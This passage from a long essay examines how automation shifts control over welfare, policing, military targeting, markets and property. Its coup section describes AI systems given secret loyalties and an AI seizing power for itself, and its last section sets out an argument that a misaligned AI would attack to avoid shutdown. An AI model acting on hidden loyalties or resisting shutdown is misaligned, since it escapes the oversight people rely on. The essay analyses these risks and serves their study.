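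The software did the calculation that people had told it to do. Escher and colleagues cite post-mortems that blame officials' wish to be "tough on welfare" and to save money. A determined government could have sent out false debts by hand, but it would have needed many more staff, and each of them would have had a chance to see that the woman in the example had been unemployed. Some staff did notice the problem. Colleen Taylor, an experienced compliance officer, wrote to the head of her department in 2017 to explain what was wrong. Tribunal members also ruled that averaging didn't prove a debt. The government accepted their rulings in the individual cases but kept the scheme running for more than two years. Under the old system, the government could not have sent the debts unless people like Taylor had done the work.

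### Officers who forget the job

Taylor recognised the error because she had done this work without the software. Joh expects police officers to lose that kind of knowledge as machines take over their tasks. Much patrol work is easier to automate than people might imagine, because most of it is undramatic. Officers direct traffic, wait for tow trucks and fill out forms, and only 27% have ever fired a gun on duty outside training. Joh describes a patent for a self-driving police car that would take an arrested person to the station, check for outstanding warrants, read them their rights and arrange bail.

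Joh considers what would follow from this. When American judges decide whether a search was lawful, they give weight to an officer's trained sense of what looks suspicious, and they would have less reason to do so if software detected the suspicious behaviour instead. Police forces might also organise themselves very differently, and officers would spend less time with the public. That could be good for some people, because a camera can send a driver a fine without giving an officer the chance to search the car. Traffic stops are the most common contact between Americans and the police, and officers sometimes use a broken brake light as an excuse to look for guns or drugs.

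The loss of skill does more to make machine enforcement hard to revoke. If a town hasn't trained any traffic officers for 20 years and switches off its speed cameras, it will have no traffic enforcement for a while. There will also be fewer people in a position to refuse an order.

### When enforcers refuse

On 3 December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent soldiers to the parliament. Many of the soldiers moved slowly and avoided using force, and commanders later testified that they hadn't carried out orders to drag lawmakers out. Enough lawmakers got inside to vote against martial law, and it ended after about six hours. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office, it attributed the quick ending partly to citizens who resisted and to soldiers and police who performed their duties half-heartedly.

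Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-enabled coups* (2025) that if advanced AI could do the work of soldiers and officials, a handful of people could seize power without needing their cooperation.

They describe three ways this might happen. A head of state could replace people with AI systems that are openly loyal to him. Someone who helps build the systems could give them a secret loyalty, which would persist even if the army took them over and everyone there thought they obeyed the law. Or a small group, perhaps inside an AI company, could have sole access to systems exceptionally good at planning, persuasion and hacking, and use them before anyone else can respond.

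All of this depends on machines that can replace most of a security force, which no country has in December 2026. But waiting until one does would be a mistake, because people who might object to the new system would be losing their positions as it arrived. The plotters would also be taking a large risk. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups* points out that they would have to trust the AI to seize power for them and couldn't easily use people to keep it in check. If the AI had its own aims, the plotters would have made it easier for the AI to seize power for itself.

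One objection is that human refusal is too rare for its loss to matter much. In July 1942 the commander of a German police battalion in occupied Poland offered to excuse any man who didn't feel up to shooting the Jews of Józefów. According to the historian Christopher Browning, about a dozen of nearly 500 men stepped forward. Rulers can also often get around a refusal. When General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing in 1989, he went to prison and the army found other commanders.

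So nobody should rely on soldiers' consciences to prevent atrocities, least of all against people the soldiers have learned to despise. Refusal is a better check on a seizure of power, when soldiers aren't sure who will be in charge next week and may have to answer for what they did. A few refusals can be enough if they come from the units sent to seize parliament. Rulers who fear refusal also have to hold back some orders, so counting actual refusals understates the effect.

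Human disobedience has also done a lot of harm. Soldiers who disobey a lawful government carry out most military coups. Machines that obeyed the law more reliably than soldiers do would make those coups harder. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers and governments to build systems that refuse to help anyone seize power illegally. If that worked, it could be a stronger safeguard than human conscience, because a machine has no family or career that someone could threaten.

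But a refusal rule is a law in code, with the same problems the speed-limit programmers had and much higher stakes. An order to clear a square might be a lawful response to an armed mob or the start of a coup, and lawyers could disagree for months about which. The machine also has to recognise its situation. One of the Anthropic models that broke into real companies' systems in 2026 kept describing its situation as a simulation, and a plotter could tell a security system that his coup was an exercise. A thousand copies of one model will probably all make the same mistake, while soldiers in different units may judge differently.

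The safest approach would be to limit what a machine can do when it refuses an order. It could decline to carry out a doubtful order and refer it to a court, without acting against the person who gave it. Even that would give machines some power over an elected government, since a police force that refuses to act can bring a government down. People therefore need a way to overrule a mistaken refusal, but if the president can do it alone, the safeguard is useless against a president trying to become a dictator, which is the case it is meant for. If a court and the legislature, for example, had to agree to overrule a refusal, a would-be dictator would have to win over or replace several people.

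## Who controls force when machines select the targets?

Soldiers can refuse to fire on a school only if they know it is a school. The crew of a ship that launches a cruise missile at a town hundreds of miles away sees only coordinates and trusts that somebody has checked what is there. Software now does much of that checking, and much of the earlier search for targets. If the software is wrong, the crew's conscience won't prevent the strike, because they can't see the mistake.

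### From sensor to strike

Suppose an army wants to destroy rocket launchers that the enemy hides in barns. An attack on one of them goes roughly like this:

1. Satellites, drones and radars record the area, while intelligence agencies add intercepted calls and informers' reports.
2. Someone has to spot the launcher in all this material. Software can now search the images and mark anything that looks like one.
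3. An analyst works out what the object is and proposes it as a target. Software brings the images, calls and reports together on one map, and can propose targets itself.
4. Other staff check that the information is still correct, look for schools and hospitals nearby, estimate how many civilians the attack would kill and ask a lawyer whether it is legal. Software helps with the estimates and can warn that a record is old.
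5. A planner chooses an aircraft and a bomb, sometimes from options that software has ranked.
6. A commander approves the attack.
7. A crew launches the weapon, which generally steers itself to the coordinates.

The approval in step 6 is the part people most want to keep human, but by then software has shaped nearly everything the commander sees.

The US military does much of this work on Palantir's Maven Smart System, which analyses data from satellites, drones, radars and intelligence reports to identify potential targets. According to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Hudson, 2026), Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 US strikes in the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. Emelia Probasco, a researcher at Georgetown University, reported in 2024 that about 20 people using Maven could match a targeting cell that had needed some 2,000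 during the invasion of Iraq. Needing so few people also reduces revocability, because an army that no longer has the other 1,980 can switch Maven off only if it is willing to attack far fewer targets.

### A rule that catches the wrong system

An autonomous weapon system selects and attacks targets without further human action once somebody has activated it. US warships have carried one such weapon, the radar-guided Phalanx gun, since 1980. It can shoot down incoming missiles by itself, because a crew would often react too slowly. Newer drones in Ukraine are harder to classify. A pilot picks a tank on a screen, and the drone flies the last few hundred metres alone in case jamming cuts the radio link. A person chose that target, so the drone doesn't count as autonomous under the US definition. It would count if it could also pick a different tank when the first one drove out of sight, and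 a single software update might add that ability.

A decision-support system recommends or ranks options and leaves the formal choice to a person. Maven is one of these.

A rule that a person must approve every attack would forbid Phalanx in its automatic mode and allow Maven. Yet a warship's captain using Phalanx may have more control than an officer using Maven. The captain decides when to switch Phalanx on, and it fires only at fast objects that approach the ship, usually over open sea. An officer who has to approve 200 buildings by noon can't visit any of them, and may have no information about them except what came through the software. Accepting a target is also easier than questioning it, which takes time and requires an explanation. Automation bias makes officers even more likely to accept, so the officer may satisfy the rule with only nominal control.

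### Lavender in Gaza

The best-known example of such a system is Lavender. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine *+972* published interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, who said that Lavender rated how likely each man in Gaza was to be a militant. By their account, it marked as many as 37,000 people early in the war. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) cites the magazine's findings that soldiers often served as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender's choices, despite evidence that it was wrong as much as 10% of the time. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

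If the 10% error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. A 20-second check of a person's sex would have caught hardly any of them, because any man Lavender had wrongly marked would pass it.

The Israeli military disputes this account. It says Lavender is a database for cross-checking intelligence, not a list of people to attack, and that analysts examine each target independently. No outside investigator has examined the system, so the account depends on the word of anonymous officers, although they described their own conduct in unflattering terms.

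The officers also said that their superiors accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant and preferred to bomb men at home. If so, people made the decisions that killed most of the civilians, and those decisions would have stood even if Lavender had been perfectly accurate. The software supplied enough names for the army to apply them thousands of times.

### How long is there to look?

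O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that Maven helped US and Israeli forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war and 13,000 in the first month.

If one team had to review 1,000 targets in a day, working without breaks, it would have about 86 seconds for each. Twenty teams dividing the targets would have about 29 minutes for each. At the slower average pace of the whole month, one team would have a little over three minutes per target, and twenty teams would have about an hour.

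These figures are only illustrations. The military hasn't published how many teams it had, and staff had probably prepared many of the targets before the war. But preparation helps only if someone rechecks the old work. Twenty-nine minutes is long enough to compare a target file with a recent satellite photograph, if someone is assigned to do it.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, killing more than 150 people, most of them children.

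The evidence that the United States was responsible is strong. The missiles were Tomahawks, which neither Iran nor Israel has, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). By 11 March a US military investigation had reached the same preliminary conclusion, according to New York Times reporting cited in Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026). President Trump at first blamed Iran. In September the military still hadn't officially acknowledged responsibility, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*.

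The strike probably resulted from outdated targeting data. Two sources told Reuters (2026) that this may have been the cause, and *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises a later Bloomberg investigation that gave more detail. The school stood on land that had been part of a military compound. By 2017 walls separated it from the base, and a satellite image from 2018 showed a football pitch and playground markings. An analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main intelligence database. This account comes from unnamed officials who described an internal review that the Pentagon hasn't released.

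Maven's part in the strike is much less certain. Bloomberg's sources said some staff at Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, and that it didn't. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that no evidence showed its software was at fault. But The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* cites three CNN sources who said the Pentagon's target-development platform did carry alerts about old intelligence, and that officials ignored repeated warnings for the sake of "expediency".

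In one account people relied on a warning that never came, while in the other they received warnings and went ahead anyway. Both could be true if the sources meant different programs or kinds of warning. The difference affects the remedy, because better alerts would do little to stop officials who had decided to ignore them.

Claude, Anthropic's model, partly powers the US version of Maven. The New York Times (2026) reported that investigators had examined whether any AI model was to blame, and that Claude helps identify points of interest but doesn't directly create targets. Nobody has publicly shown that Claude had any role in choosing the school.

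A military can make this mistake without AI. In 1999 American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, after intelligence officers had used bad maps and outdated databases. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon adviser on targeting, told The Intercept (2026) that relying on outdated imagery was common, and called Minab a failure of fundamental targeting standards. Erfan's headline about the Pentagon blaming AI therefore goes too far. Software probably contributed mostly by letting the military attack so many places in one day that it had less time to recheck each one.

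Bloomberg's sources said that the Pentagon had also cut Central Command's civilian-harm prevention team from ten people to one, and that no civilian-harm official reviewed the Minab site.

Officials say humans still approve every target, according to Newser's summary of the New York Times story. If so, a person approved this target, and a rule requiring human approval would not have saved the school.

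Central Command has since tightened its procedures, partly by using more AI to verify intelligence, and Palantir has added a function that rechecks the evidence behind a target. This may well help, since a program can check the age of every record without getting tired. But it may also give the next officer another reason to assume that someone or something has already checked the evidence. Outsiders can't judge which effect is more likely while the investigation's findings stay secret. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* reports that the investigation began in March and that the military hasn't released the results.

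### The Chinese ship

That spring, during the same war, the US military prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East after an intelligence report described it as carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme, Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. According to Keating's summary of CNN's story, an analyst had used AI to produce the report, which was "entirely false", and military planes were already in the air when someone discovered this. One source believed the incident had "almost started a war".

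CNN's sources were anonymous, and the public doesn't know how the analyst used AI or how the error was discovered. The analyst may have been careless enough to cause trouble with any tool. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former US Air Force intelligence officer who now directs a wargaming programme at Stanford, told Keating that bad intelligence officers also failed to question their data before AI. She said AI makes it much easier to be confident while seeing less of where the data came from.

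No machine had any authority in this case. People wrote and circulated the report, planned the boarding and sent up the planes. People presumably also caught the mistake, which counts in favour of human checks, but nobody has said whether they caught it through a procedure or by luck.

### Why insist on human judgment?

One reason is the law of war, which requires attackers to distinguish fighters from civilians, to do everything feasible to verify a target, and to call off an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Software may become very good at distinguishing fighters from civilians. But deciding whether the harm would be excessive requires somebody to weigh lives against the advantage of, say, destroying a bridge, and better calculation doesn't supply that value judgment.

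Defenders of autonomous weapons reply that the law binds commanders, not weapons. A commander can obey the law by using a machine only where its behaviour is predictable and civilians are absent. This works for Phalanx at sea, but less well for a machine that searches a city, because the commander can't foresee what it will meet there.

Another reason is responsibility. In 2007 the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that nobody could fairly answer for a war crime committed by a truly autonomous weapon. Its programmers didn't choose the target, its commander couldn't predict the choice, and punishing a machine makes no sense. But requiring human approval, as in a system like Maven, doesn't solve this problem. The Associated Press (2026) reported that more than 120 days after Minab, there was no final accounting and the Trump administration had not directly accepted blame. The officer who approved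 the target can blame the database, the database's managers can blame the staff who ignored warnings, and Palantir says the data wasn't its job. A state could instead hold commanders liable for whatever system they choose to use, which would give them a reason to find out how it fails.

Some people also object that being killed by a machine violates human dignity. Christof Heyns, then the UN's investigator on unlawful killings, argued in 2013 that a machine can't understand what it is to take a life and so shouldn't have the power to do it. The same lack of understanding is true of an artillery shell, and a soldier who hates his victims may treat them worse than any robot would. The objection is more convincing when a system selects people because their data resembles a militant's. A man might then be killed because of whom he called and how often he changed his phone. Having an officer review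 the decision for twenty seconds would do little for his dignity, so anyone who accepts this argument should also object to some decision-support systems.

Finally, people sometimes hold back when the law would let them kill. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, describes such a case in his book *Army of None*. While his sniper team was hiding on a mountain in Afghanistan, a girl of about five or six walked around them with goats and, he believes, reported their position to Taliban fighters by radio. Scharre thinks the law of war would have allowed them to shoot her, because she was taking part in the fighting, but nobody suggested it. A machine that followed the law precisely might have fired. Programmers could add a rule about children, but they would have to think of every such rule beforehand.

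### Would machines make fewer mistakes?

Human soldiers set a low standard in some respects. In a 2006 US Army survey, only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines in Iraq agreed that they should treat all noncombatants with dignity and respect. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that machines could do better. A robot doesn't need to protect itself, so it could wait until it was sure of a target, and it wouldn't take revenge for a dead friend.

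Each side can cite a famous accident. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. The ship's computer had correctly shown the plane climbing, but some of the crew, who were fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, believed it was descending to attack. In 2003 an American Patriot air-defence system mistook a British jet for a missile. Its operators, who had about a minute to decide, trusted the system and killed both airmen.

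Better evidence would compare many similar strikes with and without the software, and hardly any exists. In *Maven's dawn*, a study for Airwars, a group that records civilian casualties, Shabibi (2026) examined the early use of Maven in Somalia. He found that civilian harm rose after Maven arrived, and he found no evidence that the software had reduced it. This weakens the claim that AI targeting has already proved safer. But it doesn't show that Maven caused the rise, because the Trump administration also loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017 and carried out many more strikes. The military could settle much of this by publishing its own comparison of strikes with and without Maven.

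Software that lowers the error rate in targeting could still lead to more civilian deaths if it also increases the number of strikes. Suppose human analysts prepare 100 targets and get 5% wrong, leading to five mistaken strikes. If software lets them prepare 1,000 targets and they get only 2% wrong, there are 20 mistaken strikes, four times as many.

So far, the Iran war doesn't support the argument that the extra strikes end a war sooner and save lives overall. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory", and the fighting was still going on in late November, almost nine months after the war began. Targeting software doesn't decide whether to fight in this way, but producing targets faster may discourage people from thinking about that decision.

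Arkin is right that machines that don't feel anger could prevent some of the crimes that frightened or vengeful soldiers commit on their own initiative. But governments order many of the worst atrocities, and a machine that reliably obeys would carry those out too. The case for using machines is therefore stronger for shooting at missiles than for choosing which people to kill.

### Who decides on nuclear war?

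People who say that a human must stay in the loop for nuclear weapons often have Stanislav Petrov in mind. On 26 September 1983 he was the duty officer at a Soviet early-warning centre when satellite data indicated that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm, although he wasn't certain. The satellites had registered sunlight on high clouds as missile launches.

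Petrov's job was several steps before any decision to launch, and he couldn't have launched anything himself. But he may have prevented a false warning from reaching leaders who would have had only minutes to respond. He was well prepared to doubt the machine because he knew the system was new and unreliable, he expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles, and ground radar showed nothing. An officer without that knowledge, or without the radar, might well have passed the warning on.

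In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement is useful because each government can cite it if the other starts to automate that decision. But it is a political statement with no means of verification, and neither side seems to have wanted a machine in charge of launches. Even the Soviet Perimeter system, or "Dead Hand", built to ensure retaliation if an attack killed the leadership, seems to have left the final launch to officers in a bunker.

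The agreement also covers only the final decision to use nuclear weapons. It doesn't stop either country from using AI to interpret satellite warnings or to write intelligence reports about ships. A president with ten minutes to respond to a false warning would have complete legal authority and would be at great risk of using it badly. In the United States the president alone holds that authority, so human control of nuclear weapons there means control by one person.

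### American rules

The main US rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. It requires that these weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a human in the loop, though many people believe it does. An appropriate level might mean that a person approves each shot, or that a person decided a week earlier where to release the drones. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use, though the deputy secretary can waive this when the military need is urgent.

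The directive is about weapons, so it barely covers software that only proposes targets. It is also Pentagon policy, which the department's leaders can rewrite without asking Congress.

Those leaders want many more autonomous systems. On 30 September 2026 Pete Hegseth, who runs the department, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to spread autonomous and robotic systems across all the services. *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'* (Peniston, 2026) describes it as the military's 12th combatant command. The Pentagon hopes to launch it by October 2027 but needs approval from Congress (Weeks, 2026, *Pentagon Announces Plan To Launch 'Autonomous Warfare Command'*). A single command could make it clearer who answers for these weapons. But its general would have the job of getting more of them into use quickly, and no office of similar rank is responsible for slowing that down.

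Anthropic allowed the Pentagon to use its AI model Claude but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Early in 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused. He accepted that countries might one day need fully autonomous weapons for their defence, but said that current models weren't reliable enough. On 27 February, the day before the war with Iran began, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who endanger national security. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation.

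The Pentagon reasonably argued that an elected government should decide how to fight within the law and that a contractor shouldn't have a veto. But "any lawful purpose" is a loose limit when so little law covers autonomous weapons. A company's refusal is also a weak safeguard, because the government can buy from another company. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours, though it said its contract contained similar limits.

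Congress could settle the matter more firmly by passing limits that bind the Pentagon whatever its leaders or suppliers want. In March 2026 Senator Elissa Slotkin proposed to bar the Pentagon from killing with autonomous weapons without human authorisation, and from using AI to conduct mass surveillance of Americans or launch a nuclear weapon. She hoped to include these limits in the defence bill for 2027. But the limit on autonomous weapons has the weakness that Minab exposed, because an official with 86 seconds to decide can still authorise a strike. A stronger bill would also require someone to recheck old intelligence before an attack, and would protect the staff who do this from cuts.

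### The UN talks

International negotiations take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 member states decide by consensus. They had discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years when they met in Geneva in November 2026. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that 98 states supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons, and its objections to the rules of procedure forced some meetings to be cancelled. The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026) also lists Israel among the opponents.

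The talks ended on 21 November with a compromise. A group of government experts will draft an international instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will then decide whether to make it binding. Any one state can still prevent it from becoming law. The Swiss chair called the compromise a significant achievement, but the ICRC (2026), the Red Cross body that promotes the law of war, regretted the lack of "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate".

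Some observers want the willing states to negotiate elsewhere. Governments did this with landmines in 1997 and cluster bombs in 2008, producing treaties that ban both. The United States, Russia and China never joined either. The landmine ban still discouraged production and use for many years, but Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave it in 2025 because they feared Russia. A treaty on autonomous weapons would probably have the same problem, since the countries most likely to build the weapons would be the least likely to sign.

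The talks also concern weapons that attack without human intervention. Unless the experts extend the text to software that proposes targets, even a strict and binding treaty would permit a list of 1,000 targets that included a school, as long as a person approved each target.

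## Who controls resources when machines trade, invest and manage?

A town can own its waterworks without controlling them. Suppose software from an outside company decides how hard to run the pumps, which pipes to replace and what to pay for chemicals, and the town has let its own engineers go. The town still owns the waterworks, but if the company doubles its fee, the town has to pay or go without water.

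Owning a resource, deciding how it is used, and being able to manage without whoever runs it are therefore three different things, and people can keep ownership while losing the other two.

This problem is older than AI. In 1932 Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means pointed out that shareholders owned America's big companies while salaried managers ran them. Shareholders could at least sell their shares or vote for other managers, and many were available. Software can be harder to replace. In 2020 the Financial Times estimated that Aladdin, a program owned by the investment company BlackRock, helped manage more than $21 trillion, much of it for other firms. People at those firms still chose the investments, but a firm that wanted to leave would first have had to move its records and risk calculations to another system.

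### Do machines make 85% of stock trades?

Conn's November 2017 article gives no source for Yampolskiy's claim that AIs make over 85% of all stock trades. Other figures from around that time don't support it. In May, WFAE's *Data-Driven Traders Begin To Dominate Financial Markets* (2017) reported that investors who rely on algorithms accounted for about a third of US trading. A month later, a JPMorgan analyst estimated that people who pick individual stocks accounted for about 10% of trading, and passive and quantitative investing for about 60%, according to Markets Media's *JPM* (2017).

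The closest match to Yampolskiy's claim came a year later, when Peters (2018), in *WSJ*, quoted a Wall Street Journal estimate that roughly 85% of trading was on autopilot, "controlled by machines, models, or passive investing formulas". That includes index funds, which buy every share on a list and need no AI to do so. The World Economic Forum's *Has automated trading hijacked the stock market?* (2018) attributed about 40% of trades to passive investments of this kind. So 85% is a reasonable figure for trades that no person chose individually, but a bad one for trades decided by AI.

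A large share of trading is also weak evidence of a large share of wealth. A firm that buys and sells the same $100 stock a thousand times in a day adds $100,000 to recorded purchases and may own nothing by evening.

### The Flash Crash

Fast trading can do a lot of damage to the people whose money is being traded. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell sharply and mostly recovered within about half an hour.

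According to the regulators' report that September, an investment company had set a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its target was to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose software trades in fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and quickly traded them back and forth. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster, even though there were few real buyers. In one 14-second period, these traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold.

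Then the exchange's software stopped trading in the contracts for five seconds, and their price began to recover. Many individual shares were still falling, and some sold for a cent. The exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades. In 2016 a British trader, Navinder Sarao, pleaded guilty to fraud and to placing orders he meant to cancel, which American prosecutors said had contributed to the crash.

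Regulators responded by introducing automatic pauses. Trading in a single share now stops if its price moves too far too fast, and the whole US market stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls by 7%, as it did four times in March 2020. People are too slow to step in themselves, but they can set the limits beforehand, as they do for an electricity grid.

Brokers also had to limit the orders that their own and their customers' software could send. *Equity Trading in the 21st Century*, a paper that the trading firm Knight Capital had commissioned, supported that rule when it was proposed. On 1 August 2012, with the rule in force, Knight installed new software incorrectly and lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. Its engineers had the authority to stop the program but didn't know what was wrong, and at one point they made the problem worse by removing the new code from the servers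 where it worked. Knight's shareholders had to give up most of the company to the investors who rescued it.

Pauses can cause trouble too. The DESK's *SEC report on algo trading highlights lack of joint oversight* notes that the Bank of England thought pauses on one exchange might have amplified a sudden fall in the pound in 2016. It adds that no regulator could see most US Treasury trading across both the cash and futures markets. But a ban on automated trading would sacrifice real benefits. The *Staff Report on Algorithmic Trading in U.S. Capital Markets* (2020), from the SEC, the main US markets regulator, found that automated trading had improved many measures of market quality in normal conditions, though some types may make periods of stress worse.

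### Agents that spend money

Machines also decide who can borrow. Upstart, an American company that assesses loan applicants for lenders, reported in 2024 that about 90% of the loans on its platform went through without human involvement on its side. The lenders still own the money and can change which loans they will fund.

AI agents can now also buy and sell things for people. In December 2025 Anthropic gave 69 employees $100 each and had Claude interview them about what they wanted to buy and sell. Their agents then bargained with one another without consulting anyone. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, including one in which an agent bought a man a snowboard identical to one he already owned.

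Anthropic also ran versions of the market in which each person had an even chance of getting a weaker model. An agent using the stronger model sold a broken folding bike for $65, while one using the weaker model sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. On average, the stronger model got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer; the median price was $12. Telling an agent to bargain hard made no statistically significant difference.

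The people with weaker agents didn't seem to notice their disadvantage. They rated their deals as just as fair as people with stronger agents did, and of the 28 who had each model once in the mixed markets, 11 preferred what the weaker one had got them. The participants were volunteers from the company that makes the agents, and they were trading things like ping-pong balls. But an owner who can't tell that her agent is getting her bad deals has no reason to replace it, even if replacing it would be easy.

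Claude has also run a small shop in Anthropic's offices. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the shop lost money at first, partly because staff talked Claude into selling metal cubes at a loss. With newer models and better tools, the shop mostly stopped having loss-making weeks. An AI "chief executive" meant to impose discipline approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. It worked better to make the shopkeeper check prices and delivery times before giving a quote.

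The shop still needed people to stack the shelves and to approve every purchase, because Claude had no way to pay suppliers. A member of staff stopped it from signing a contract for onions that would have broken a 1958 law. When employees convinced it that a colleague called Mihir had won an election for chief executive, the project's overseers took the job back. Today's models are much better and would probably make fewer of these mistakes. But the mistakes also kept people paying attention, and a shop that ran smoothly for five years might have nobody left who knew its suppliers.

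### Getting richer while losing influence

The original version of *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways people could lose economic power. In relative disempowerment, people stay well off, perhaps through shares or government payments, but make a shrinking proportion of the economy's decisions. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks rich, either because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials or because nobody maintains the supply chains people depend on.

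Relative disempowerment can become absolute through rising prices. Suppose a family's income doubles from $50,000 to $100,000, but machine-run firms bid up land and energy so much that the rent, food and heating that used to cost the family $30,000 now cost $120,000, more than its entire income. Something slightly similar is already happening with electricity. The independent monitor of PJM, the largest US power grid, has blamed data centres for much of a recent rise in the grid's costs, though for now the bidders are companies that people own.

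A hypothetical example shows how the relative kind could develop without people noticing. Software initially directs 1% of all wealth, and that wealth grows by 15% a year while the rest grows by 3%. The ratio of machine-directed wealth to the rest starts at 1/99 and grows each year by a factor of 1.15/1.03, or about 1.1165. The two are equal when 1.1165^*t* = 99, which gives a *t* of about 42 years.

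For most of that time the change is easy to ignore. The machine-directed share is about 3% after 10 years, 8% after 20, 22% after 30 and 45% after 40. Meanwhile the wealth that people direct more than triples, so they may feel they are doing well.

The timing depends heavily on the growth rates. If machine-directed wealth grows by 8% a year instead of 15%, it takes about 97 years to reach half of all wealth. Growth of 15% also gets harder to sustain as that wealth grows, because by the time software directs half of all wealth, the total would have to be growing by 9% a year.

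Who owns the pot matters even more. If it belongs to millions of savers who can move their money to a different manager, they have delegated half the world's investment decisions and can take them back. If they also withdrew a little over 10% of the pot each year for their own use, the rest would grow by only 3% a year and never pass 1% of the total. If a few founders own the pot, some humans are in charge, but most people are not. If savers own it but every manager relies on the same software and nobody could run the investments without it, their right to leave is nominal. If the software itself owns the pot, no human owner could take money out, and only a government could redirect it.

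### Can a machine own property?

AI systems are legally property and can't own anything themselves. But in the 2010s the American law professor Shawn Bayern argued that company law might let software effectively own property.

Suppose a woman sets up a limited liability company with herself as its only member. She puts money into it and writes an operating agreement that requires the company to do whatever a program decides. Then she resigns. The company is still a legal person and owns the money, but it has no human members. Some states dissolve a company that has had no members for a few months, though two companies that owned each other might get around that.

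Other lawyers doubt that courts would accept such an arrangement. In 2021 Wyoming passed a law that let an algorithm manage a company, but only if the code could still be changed, which leaves a way to take back control. Cryptocurrency may matter more in practice, because whoever has the secret key can spend the money. A program with the only copy of a key would control the money whether or not it was the legal owner.

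Several US states have moved to rule out machine ownership. *Can AI Be Conscious in Ohio?* counts bills in twelve states that deny AI legal personhood, declare it non-conscious or make related rules. Four had passed, in Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee. Tennessee's governor signed its law in April 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *News Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026* (2026).

Denying personhood to AI doesn't close Bayern's route, because the company would be the legal owner. Ohio's bill would also bar an AI from owning property or holding a leadership position in a business (Strohacker 2025, *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*). The bill was still in a House committee in August 2026, according to the Ohio Senate's *Declare A.I. systems nonsentient; prohibit legal personhood*. Even if it passes, a company could comply by having a human director sign whatever the software recommends.

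### The case for giving AIs property

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that AIs should be able to own property, make contracts and sue those who harm them, because this would make people safer. The argument concerns future AIs that can plan far ahead, have goals that conflict with ours and might win a fight against us. It doesn't depend on whether such AIs are conscious.

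The owner of an AI with the wrong goals will want to switch it off or retrain it, and the AI can't achieve its goals if that happens. Salib and Goldstein illustrate the result with invented payoffs:

| | AI attacks | AI leaves humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
| **Humans leave AI alone** | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does. It gets 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the other side holds back, and 1,000 instead of nothing if the other side attacks. So both attack and end up with 1,000 each, although both would have had 3,000 if they had held back. Threatening to punish the AI doesn't help, because it already expects people to switch it off. A peace treaty doesn't help either, because if one side broke it and won, there would be no court left to complain to.

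A court can enforce small contracts, though. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time, which it could use for its own goals. In the model, each such trade is worth 3 to each side, so 1,667 trades bring each side 5,001, slightly more than a successful attack would. An AI that owns things also has something to lose, so a court can fine it.

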